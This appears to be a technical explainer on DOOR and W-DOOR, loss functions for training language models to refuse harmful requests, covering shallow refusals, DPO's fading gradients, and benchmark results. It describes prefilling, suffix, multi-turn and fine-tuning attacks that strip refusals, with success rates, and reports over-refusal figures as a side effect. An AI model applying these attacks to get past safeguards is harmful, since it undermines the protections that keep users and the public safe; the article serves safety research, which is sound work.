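# DOOR: Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal in Language Model Safety Training

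## How models are trained to refuse, and how refusals fail

Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR) is a loss function for training language models to refuse harmful requests. Zhao, Cai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* as a safety-training replacement for direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method. They posted the paper in March 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

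DOOR's training objective has one term that trains the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun, and another that lowers the probability of harmful answers. Both ideas had appeared in separate papers by mid-2024. The argument for combining them depends on an explanation of why ordinary refusal training fails.

### Teaching a model to refuse

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and whatever tokens the answer already contains, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

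$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. Nothing in the formula separates tokens that the model produced from tokens that somebody else typed into its answer.

The simplest way to add refusals is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers pair each harmful request with a refusal $y^s$ (the "s" is for safe) and adjust the weights to minimise

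$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^s_t \mid x, y^s_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable. No harmful answer appears in it, so the model gets examples of what to write and none of what to avoid.

DPO uses both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from an older and more laborious procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There a separate reward model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and the language model trains to earn high scores without drifting far from its starting point. The best possible model under that objective has a known form:

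$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training (usually the model that came out of SFT). The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers it cancels, and the reward model drops out altogether. In safety training the preferred answer is the refusal $y^s$ and the rejected one is a harmful answer $y^h$. Write $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y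 \mid x)$ for how far an answer's log-probability has moved from its value in the reference model. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y^s) - \Delta(y^h)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

At the start of training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both $\Delta$ terms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value in the DOOR experiments, the loss drops to about 0.41 if the refusal doubles in probability and the harmful answer halves. It drops to the same value if the refusal's probability stays the same and the harmful answer's falls to a quarter. Zhao and colleagues base their criticism of DPO on the fact that the loss depends only on the gap between the two $\Delta$ terms.

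Both SFT and preference training do reduce harmful answers, at a cost. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT and, separately, with ORPO, another method that learns from preferred and rejected answers. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked requests that a model answers harmfully in the opinion of a judge, here another language model. On a set of harmful requests, some of them disguised, the ASR was 65.5 percent for the base model, 34.3 percent after SFT and 1.2 percent after ORPO. Over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests that merely sound alarming, went from 6.0 percent to 59.6 and 34.4 percent respectively. (The ORPO run used a different mix of prompts, so the loss function may not explain the whole difference.)

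### Refusals a few tokens deep

Refusals tend to start with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1 percent of the replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the base version of the model, which has had no safety training and answered harmfully 68.6 percent of the time, and forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The harmful share fell to 2.1 percent. With the same opening, base Gemma-7B's share fell from 85.4 percent to 1.0 percent. A model therefore needs very little training to look safe, because a base model can already complete a refusal once it has the first few words.

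Safety training seems to take this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of safety-trained models and their base versions at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. To show why this is a problem, they give an extreme example in which training reduces the probability of the first harmful token to zero but leaves the rest of the answer certain once that token is in place. The full answer then has zero probability, so it never appears in normal use. But a model given the first token would still complete the answer, because training hasn't changed its later predictions.

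Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* that two Llama-3 models almost never refused a request if they had not done so at once. Across 800 attacked requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced refusal words within its first five tokens 478 times and later than that twice. For the 70B version, the counts were 441 and two.

Refusals fail partly because of the training data. Qi and colleagues point out that people writing SFT examples never write an answer that starts to help and then declines. RLHF leaves a similar gap because it scores the model's own answers. Once those reliably open with a refusal, the model rarely produces a harmful opening for training to correct.

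Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical argument that covers both SFT and DPO. They assume that after some position in an answer, the base model already gives the correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The softmax, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, responds very little to changes in those scores when one outcome is nearly certain. They show that, at the start of training, the gradient of the next-token probabilities beyond that position is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where the constant $C$ bounds how fast the raw scores can change. Late refusal tokens therefore contribute almost nothing to the updates, which concentrate on the first few tokens.

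The theorem in DOOR rests on an assumption much stronger than the paper's measurements support. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token climbs steeply after the opening, but only to about one half. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound equals $C$, which rules out nothing. The theorem therefore gives a plausible direction for the effect but no estimate of its size.

How shallow DPO's safety training is depends on how DPO is run as well as on its formula. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a version of DPO that runs in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models, and resisted prefilling better.

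### Prefilling attacks

An attacker can exploit a shallow refusal by writing the first words of the model's reply. Suppose, as a harmless example, that a model has been trained to answer requests for a family soup recipe with "I cannot share that recipe." The attacker starts the reply with "Step one: chop the" and lets the model continue. The most natural next word is "onions", and the training has little influence at this point because it focused on making the reply start with "I cannot".

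In a prefilling attack, the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens of the answer, called the harmful prefix, and the model generates freely from position $k+1$. The attacker changes neither the request nor the weights but needs control over the reply, which anyone running an open-weight model has. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully in 42.1 percent of cases with five prefilled tokens and 57.0 percent with forty. Newer open-weight models are still vulnerable. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B gave harmful answers to at most 5 percent of test requests in normal use, and to between 64 and 89 percent under prefilling.

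Suffix attacks exploit the same weakness by adding optimized text to the request. Attackers typically choose text that makes the model more likely to begin its response agreeably, so the model in effect writes the prefix itself.

### Fine-tuning attacks

A fine-tuning attack changes the model itself, unlike a prefilling attack. The attacker continues training the model on data of their own choosing until it no longer refuses, after which it complies with plain harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes this threat for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain, and for hosted models that companies let customers fine-tune. In both cases, the attacker uses ordinary SFT with different examples.

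Their results defined the problem. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo respond to nearly any harmful instruction. Users could also weaken refusals unintentionally, though to a lesser extent, by fine-tuning on common, harmless instruction data. The models tested are now out of date, but the 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* still describes open fine-tuning interfaces as an inherent risk for commercial and open-source models.

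Shallow refusals probably make fine-tuning attacks easier. In a 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six gradient steps, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed the most. A defence against prefilling has to work on unfamiliar inputs with the weights fixed, so it may not withstand fine-tuning, which changes the weights that hold the defence. Zhao and colleagues mention fine-tuning attacks as related work but do not test any on a DOOR-trained model.

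### The methods DOOR builds on

The most direct repair for a shallow refusal is to put the missing case into the training data. Qi and colleagues did this with prefix augmentation: they placed the opening of a harmful answer in front of the refusal and trained the model to produce the refusal from there. In the soup example the full text would read "Step one: chop the onions. I cannot share that recipe." It is not natural prose, which is why such examples never arise by themselves. The loss for one example is

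$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid x, y^h_{\le k})$$

where $y^h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ was zero, which is plain SFT; otherwise they drew it evenly from 1 to 100. They used 256 harmful requests, and mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own earlier replies to preserve its general abilities.

The success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat dropped from 42.1 to 2.8 percent with five prefilled tokens and from 57.0 to 4.5 percent with forty. The method also helped against the suffix attack GCG, though less, reducing its success rate from 65.6 to 19.0 percent on one benchmark. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The method has no loss term that acts directly on the harmful answer. Harmful tokens lose probability only because the refusal gains it, and in each example this happens only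 at the point where the text switches from the harmful answer to the refusal. The resulting model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though somewhat less than the original in several cases.

Yuan and colleagues, who first posted their paper in July 2024, went after the single switching point. Their decoupled refusal training keeps the prefix-augmented loss and adds a second term:

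$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, y^h_{<t})$$

DOOR trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position in a harmful answer, so a 200-token answer provides 200 training examples of stopping. With 3,000 harmful instructions in the training data, DOOR reduced Llama-3-70B's average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks to 8.8 percent, compared with 70.6 percent under standard safety tuning. The model's helpfulness score fell only slightly, from 81.9 to 81.4. On one of the six attacks, the ASR was 25.0 percent with prefix augmentation alone and 4.0 percent with DOOR. People judged these answers by hand, which is slower than using an automatic judge but probably more trustworthy.

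Decoupled refusal training has no unlearning term either. It uses the harmful tokens as context, and the loss never penalises them directly. Training usually still makes them less likely, because next-token probabilities sum to one. Raising the probability of "sorry" at each position lowers the combined probability of the other tokens, and the harmful continuation is usually the main alternative.

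Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, came at the problem from unlearning, which means training a model to lose something it can already produce. Their Safe Unlearning loss, written with the same $\Delta$ as the DPO loss, has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\!-\beta\,\Delta(y^h)\big)\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

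The DOOR loss has three parts. The first lowers the probability of harmful answers, as in negative preference optimization (NPO), a loss that weakens as the unwanted answer becomes unlikely. The second is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals. The third, a retain loss, is ordinary training on harmless requests $x'$ and their answers $y'$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ balance the parts. Zhang and colleagues present the loss as a light extension of NPO, not as their main contribution.

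The training set contained 100 harmful instructions, and the test set contained 100 others. Prefilling succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87 percent of the time with no defence, 88 percent after SFT on refusals, and never after Safe Unlearning. The SFT result is a clear example of shallow refusal. Safe Unlearning also increased over-refusal, from 4.0 to 29.6 percent on that model but only from 2.8 to 7.2 percent on Mistral-7B.

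Every refusal in Safe Unlearning's training data starts at the beginning of the reply. Zhao and colleagues identify prefix augmentation as what the method was missing, but it stopped every prefilling attempt in Zhang and colleagues' tests without it. DPO with a small $\beta$ did too, on both models, with over-refusal of 35.6 percent on Llama and 24.4 percent on Mistral. The prefilling test used a predefined opening line, so it provides little evidence about prefixes that run well into an answer. The result still counts against any flat claim that DPO cannot resist prefilling.

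In its basic form, DOOR is almost the same as the Safe Unlearning loss with Qi and colleagues' harmful prefixes placed before the refusals. Zhao and colleagues therefore had to show both that the combination works better than its parts and that DPO's trouble with refusals has a more fundamental cause than a badly chosen $\beta$.

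## The DOOR and W-DOOR losses and the argument against DPO

Each DOOR training example combines a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y^s$ and a harmful answer $y^h$. Safety-trained models seldom write harmful answers, so Zhao and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the main model on a small existing set of harmful requests and answers, then use the copy to answer many more requests. Its answers supply the harmful prefixes and the text the main model has to unlearn.

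### The refusal term

The first term is prefix augmentation with a random prefix length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid x, y^h_{<k})\big], \qquad k \sim \text{Uniform}\{1,\dots,K\}$$

If the formula is read literally, the prefix is empty when $k=1$, so one example in $K$ is an ordinary refusal, compared with half in Qi and colleagues' version.

### The unlearning term

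The obvious way to make a harmful answer less likely is gradient ascent on the usual training loss, which means minimising $\log \pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)$. This objective has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability can decrease without limit. The gradient also doesn't weaken as the answer becomes less likely. For a one-token answer, it pushes the token's logit down with strength $1-\pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)$, which is largest when the token is already almost impossible.

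Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tried gradient ascent on a benchmark where a model must forget the biographies of invented authors. The model's general usefulness dropped quickly to zero and it began to write gibberish. Their replacement, NPO, is the DPO loss with the preferred answer left out. Write $r_h = \pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^h \mid x)$ for the harmful answer's probability as a fraction of its value in the reference model. Then

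$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r_h)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r_h^{\beta})\big]$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2\,r_h^{\beta}}{1+r_h^{\beta}}$$

At the start of training, $r_h = 1$ and $w = 1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, $w$ falls to 0.18 when the harmful answer has become 100 times less likely, and to 0.02 when it has become 10,000 times less likely. A smaller $\beta$ makes $w$ fall more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

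Zhang, Lin and colleagues also prove that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof covers a two-class logistic model with fewer examples than dimensions and nearly unrelated inputs, which is very different from a language model. The benchmark results were consistent with the proof. When the model had to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that produced meaningful forgetting and kept the model useful.

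The weight $w$ doesn't act as a brake at first, though, because it equals 1 for every example when training begins. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism, and two of its authors, Licong Lin and Song Mei, also co-wrote the NPO and DOOR papers. It also objects to measuring progress against the reference model, because training then pushes down an answer to which that model already gave a low probability as hard as one it had memorised, so effort goes to the wrong examples. The paper's own variant drops the reference model, but DOOR, published five months later, keeps it.

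### The combined loss

DOOR is the sum of the two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid x, y^h_{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(-\beta \log r_h)\Big]$$

A model trained on this alone could learn to refuse everything, so Zhao and colleagues mix in a retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

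The DOOR experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives the harmless examples four times the weight of the safety loss. Retain losses can help unlearning as well as general ability. In the NPO tests, raising the retain weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting, but raising it further to 5 made forgetting worse. DOOR's ratio of four falls between 2 and 5, where the benefit was shrinking. However, the NPO tests involved forgetting facts about invented authors, which is a different task from refusing, so they are a weak guide to the right setting for DOOR.

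AdamW, the optimiser used for DOOR, rescales gradients, so doubling every term in the loss changes very little. Changing the ratio between terms, for example by doubling only one, has a much larger effect, and this affects the comparison with DPO.

### How DPO's push fades

Let $r_s$ be the refusal's probability divided by its value in the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m = \beta(\log r_s - \log r_h)$ is the margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and

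$$\sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = \frac{r_h^{\beta}}{r_s^{\beta}+r_h^{\beta}}$$

Call this weight $v$. A training step then moves the model in the direction

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta v\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^s \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)\big]$$

The weight starts at one half and falls steadily as the margin grows, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also derives.

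Zhao and colleagues simplify further by treating an answer as a single token. Let $s_y$ be the raw score of token $y$. For a softmax,

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla s_y - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla s_{y'}]$$

The second part is an average over all tokens and is the same for both answers, so it cancels in DPO. This leaves $\beta v\,[\nabla s_{y^s} - \nabla s_{y^h}]$, which raises the refusal's score and lowers the harmful answer's score with equal weight.

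Their first complaint is that $v$ shrinks too early. If the refusal's score has gained $C$ more than the harmful answer's, $v$ is below $e^{-\beta C}$, and they conclude that DPO stops raising the refusal's probability once it is "a bit" ahead. For a single token, this is an overstatement, because with $\beta = 0.5$ the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer must improve ninefold before $v$ halves.

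The complaint is much stronger for answers of realistic length, because small changes add up. If each token of a 200-token harmful answer loses 5 percent of its probability, the individual tokens are hardly less likely than before, but the log-probability of the whole answer falls by about 10.3, and $v$ drops to about 0.006 even if the refusal has gained nothing.

The push never reaches zero. When $m$ is large, $v$ is roughly $e^{-m}$, so the margin keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. NPO is slow and steady for the same reason. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a DPO margin of 1,540 after 2,000 steps. Under IPO, a related loss with a fixed target, the margin stayed near its target of 5. Wrongly labelled pairs do limit DPO's margin. In a separate test, the final margin fell from 1,041 to 114 when 5 percent of the labels were wrong.

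DPO's shrinking gradient is a problem in practice because the retain loss's gradient does not shrink with it. If all the gradients shrank by the same factor, AdamW would largely undo the effect. When $v$ is 0.006, the harmless examples determine almost all of the next update.

### When the refusal itself becomes less likely

A growing margin is compatible with a refusal that is losing probability. Suppose that $\beta = 0.5$, $\log r_s = -2$ and $\log r_h = -12$. The refusal is now 7.4 times less likely than in the reference model, and the harmful answer about 163,000 times less likely. Then $r_s^{\beta} = e^{-1}$, $r_h^{\beta} = e^{-6}$, and

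$$v = \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-1}+e^{-6}} \approx 0.0067$$

That is one seventy-fifth of the starting weight. DPO treats the pair as nearly finished although the refusal has lost most of its probability.

Losses of this kind do occur. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training GPT-2 Medium on 100 preference pairs. Between the first and thousandth epochs, the average log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −247 to −308, while that of the rejected answers fell from −259 to −437. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both also fell in Pythia-410M, another small model, and that the lost probability moved to outputs the model already favoured.

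The one-token analysis in the DOOR paper does not explain such a decline. If training could adjust each score independently, raising the refusal's score and lowering the harmful answer's would always make the refusal more likely. But *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a token's score is the inner product of a vector $W_y$ for that token and a vector $h$ that the model computes from the prompt, so changing $h$ can affect every token's score. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^s}-W_{y^h}$. If the preferred token has the vector $(1,0)$ and the rejected one $(1,-1)$, $h$ moves in the direction $(0,1)$. This leaves the preferred token's score unchanged and greatly raises the score of a third token with the vector $(-1,1)$. The same step also adjusts the token vectors, which does favour the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that the more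 alike the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors are, the more strongly training pushes down the preferred answer's probability.

This happened even with one prompt and one-token answers. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39 on average, while the probabilities of other tokens, including "No" and "Never", rose. In a safety test, they tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more often using DPO, but its refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

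That last figure is due in large part to the data. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals, so training discouraged text very similar to the text it was meant to encourage. When the answers were more distinct and labelled by humans, the preferred ones became more likely. DOOR's pairs always contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, which should make the decline less likely. Razin and colleagues also found that adding an SFT term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals, and that training on only the 5 percent of pairs whose answers were least similar raised refusals further. DPO with an SFT term is therefore a natural comparison for DOOR, but Zhao and colleagues do not list it among their baselines.

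### The gradient of DOOR

With the prefix left out, as in the paper's own analysis, the DOOR loss gives

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^s \mid x) - w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)$$

The refusal's gradient has a coefficient of 1 whatever has happened to the harmful answer. In the worked example $w$ is about 0.005, so unlearning has almost stopped while refusal training carries on. Substituting the softmax formula for one-token answers gives

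$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \nabla s_{y^s} - w\,\nabla s_{y^h} - (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla s_y]$$

Zhao and colleagues print a different version in both the first preprint and the conference paper. It omits the factor 2 in their loss, so the harmful answer's coefficient is $r_h^{\beta}/(1+r_h^{\beta})$ and the last term's coefficient is $1/(1+r_h^{\beta})$. Both would be one half at the start of training. The NPO paper and Fan and colleagues include the 2 in their gradients. The left side of Zhao and colleagues' version also has an incorrect factor of $1/\beta$.

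The error matters because Zhao and colleagues credit the last term with better generalization. This term lowers every answer's score in proportion to that answer's probability. With the correct coefficient, $1-w$, the term is zero at the start of training and appears only as the harmful answer becomes unlikely. The first DOOR step without a prefix therefore points in the same direction as the first DPO step, $\nabla s_{y^s}-\nabla s_{y^h}$, and the two methods diverge only later.

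The initial safety push is $\beta/2$, or 0.25, for DPO and 1 for DOOR. If the training code follows the printed formulas, using $\alpha = 0.2$ for both methods gives DPO a quarter of DOOR's initial safety push relative to the retain loss. A fair test of the two formulas would tune $\alpha$ separately for each.

Zhao and colleagues also state that the effective learning rate for the refusal's score is "always 1". This counts only the first term. The refusal is itself one of the answers in the average, so if scores could move independently, the total push on its score would be

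$$1-(1-w)\,\pi_\theta(y^s \mid x)$$

The table below shows the pushes for a refusal that starts at a probability of 0.5 and a harmful answer that starts at 0.3. The second row uses the changed probabilities from the worked example. In the third row, the refusal's probability has reached 0.99 instead.

| Refusal probability now | Harmful probability now | DPO push on refusal | DOOR push on refusal | DOOR push on harmful answer | DOOR push on all other answers, summed |
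|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.068 | 0.000002 | 0.003 | 0.93 | −0.005 | −0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.000002 | 0.0009 | 0.015 | −0.005 | −0.010 |

The second row is the best case for DOOR. About 93 percent of the probability is on answers that are neither the refusal nor the known harmful text. DOOR shifts probability from these answers to the refusal, while DPO does almost nothing. By the third row, DOOR's push has faded to 0.015. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains why this happens in all SFT. The gradient at each position is the model's prediction minus the target, so it shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches the target. The rate is therefore not constant, but the fading does no harm because there is little left to gain. DOOR's advantage is that its refusal training stops when the refusal is likely, whereas DPO's stops when the harmful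 answer is unlikely enough relative to the refusal.

This advantage comes from DOOR's SFT term, not from the interaction of its two terms. SFT lowers the probability of other answers through normalisation, and the unlearning term reduces this pressure because its contribution has the opposite sign. SFT on refusals alone would apply the pressure at full strength from the first step.

The argument about generalization is even looser. Zhao and colleagues point out that a DPO update could raise the probability of some third answer if that answer's gradient aligns with the update. This is close to the mechanism that Razin and colleagues work out in detail, and it concerns unfamiliar answers to a familiar request. But DOOR's claimed benefit is for unfamiliar requests, including new jailbreaks, and the gradient at a training request does not determine how the model responds to them. The paper presents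 this benefit only as a possibility, and no theorem supports it.

Leaving out the prefix removes the part of DOOR aimed most directly at prefilling. With a prefix, the refusal term acts on the model's predictions after the harmful opening, while the unlearning term acts on the whole harmful answer. The two averages are then taken over different contexts, so they no longer merge into one term with coefficient $1-w$. Where the prefix ends, the two terms should reinforce each other, since one raises the probability of the refusal's first token and the other lowers the probability of the next harmful token. This is a plausible reason to combine them, but the published derivation does not cover it.

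### Weighting the tokens in W-DOOR

A refusal contains words that decide the matter, such as "Sorry", and words that merely follow. W-DOOR gives each refusal token its own weight $\omega_t$ (the paper writes $\beta_t$, which has nothing to do with $\beta$):

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \omega_t \log\pi_\theta(y^s_t \mid x, y^h_{<k}, y^s_{<t})\Big], \qquad \omega_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y^s_t \mid x, y^s_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^s_t \mid x, y^s_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

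Here $\pi^*$ is an ideally safe model. The logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ serves as a reward for each token, by the same reasoning that lets DPO work without a reward model. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the weights vary. With $\tau = 5$, a token whose probability rises from 0.01 in the reference model to 0.6 in the ideal one gets a weight of $60^{1/5}\approx 2.27$. A token with the same probability in both gets 1, and one whose probability halves gets 0.87. With $\tau = 1$, the first token's weight would be 60, far outweighing the other tokens in the sentence.

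Nobody has an ideally safe model, so Zhao and colleagues compute the token weights from a model trained with DPO, the method they are criticising. They can reasonably do this because the DPO model only has to show which tokens matter, and a separate loss makes those tokens more likely. One worry is that preference training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Those are the right tokens to stress in a refusal, but the printed formula compares the two models without a harmful prefix, so a word such as "However", which may matter only as a way out of a harmful answer, could get an ordinary weight.

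W-DOOR also changes the unlearning term. In DOOR, NPO compares the probability of the whole harmful answer with its reference value. The printed W-DOOR loss compares each token's probability separately and sums the results. For the 200-token answer whose tokens have each lost 5 percent of their probability, DOOR's unlearning weight $w$ has dropped to about 0.012, while W-DOOR's weight for each token is still 0.99. As written, W-DOOR slows unlearning much less and continues it for much longer, so the retain loss has more to protect. If W-DOOR outperforms DOOR, the cause could be this change as easily as the token weights.

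## The authors' experiments against DPO and other baselines

Zhao and colleagues tested their losses on two small open-weight models that already refused many harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It. Their safety data holds 400 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They took 180 of the requests from SORRY-Bench, which has 450 unsafe instructions in 45 categories, and 220 from HEx-PHI, which has 330 in 11 categories. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned on 110 HEx-PHI examples wrote the harmful answers. The researchers read every pair and regenerated answers where necessary. The retain loss used 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers.

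Every method ran for ten epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and with $\beta = 0.5$ where the loss includes it. The shared $\alpha$ may have put DPO at a disadvantage because its initial push towards safety is weaker. The main SFT and DPO models are strong baselines in another respect, because they were also trained with prefix augmentation.

### The tests

The team tested the prefilling attack on SORRY-Bench requests kept out of training. They ran two suffix attacks, GCG and AutoDAN (which is designed to keep its added text readable), on HarmBench, a separate set of 400 harmful behaviours. The fourth attack, a multi-turn one, moves gradually from harmless questions to a harmful one. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave every reply a yes-or-no judgement, with somewhat different instructions for each kind of attack.

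The team also ran two tests for side effects. They checked general ability with HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible ending for a short passage, and measured over-refusal with the prompts from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023).

They also tested two public Llama models with defences from other groups. One uses circuit breakers, a method from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024). The other uses Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which aims to stop fine-tuning from removing a model's safeguards.

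All figures below are percentages. Lower is safer in the four attack columns, and higher is better for HellaSwag.

| Model and method | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, original | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 57.4 | 40.4 |
| TAR | 53.6 | 35.9 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 52.2 | 30.2 |
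| SFT with prefixes | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| DPO with prefixes | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |
| **Gemma-2-2B**, original | 34.6 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 42.2 |
| SFT with prefixes | 1.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| DPO with prefixes | 6.0 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 43.8 |
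| DOOR | 0.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 44.0 |

### How much each part of DOOR contributes

Most of the protection against prefilling comes from SFT with prefix augmentation, which Qi and colleagues had already published. On Llama, it lowers the ASR from 54.7 to 7.1 percent. Adding the unlearning term lowers it by another 1.6 points, and W-DOOR's changes lower it by a further 2.1. On Gemma, SFT already reaches 1.0 percent, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

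DOOR beats DPO by 15.5 points on Llama, but SFT alone accounts for 13.9 of those points. The experiment therefore supports the criticism of DPO much better than it supports adding an unlearning term to SFT, at least for prefilling.

To isolate the effect of the prefixes, Zhao and colleagues also trained SFT, DPO and DOOR models without them and attacked each model with harmful openings of 5 to 25 tokens. Prefix augmentation made the models much safer under all three losses. Models trained without it tended to become more vulnerable as the opening grew longer. DPO gained less from the prefixes than SFT did, and its ASR was closer to NPO's, which has no refusal term. This fits the earlier argument that DPO can lower its loss mainly by making the harmful answer unlikely.

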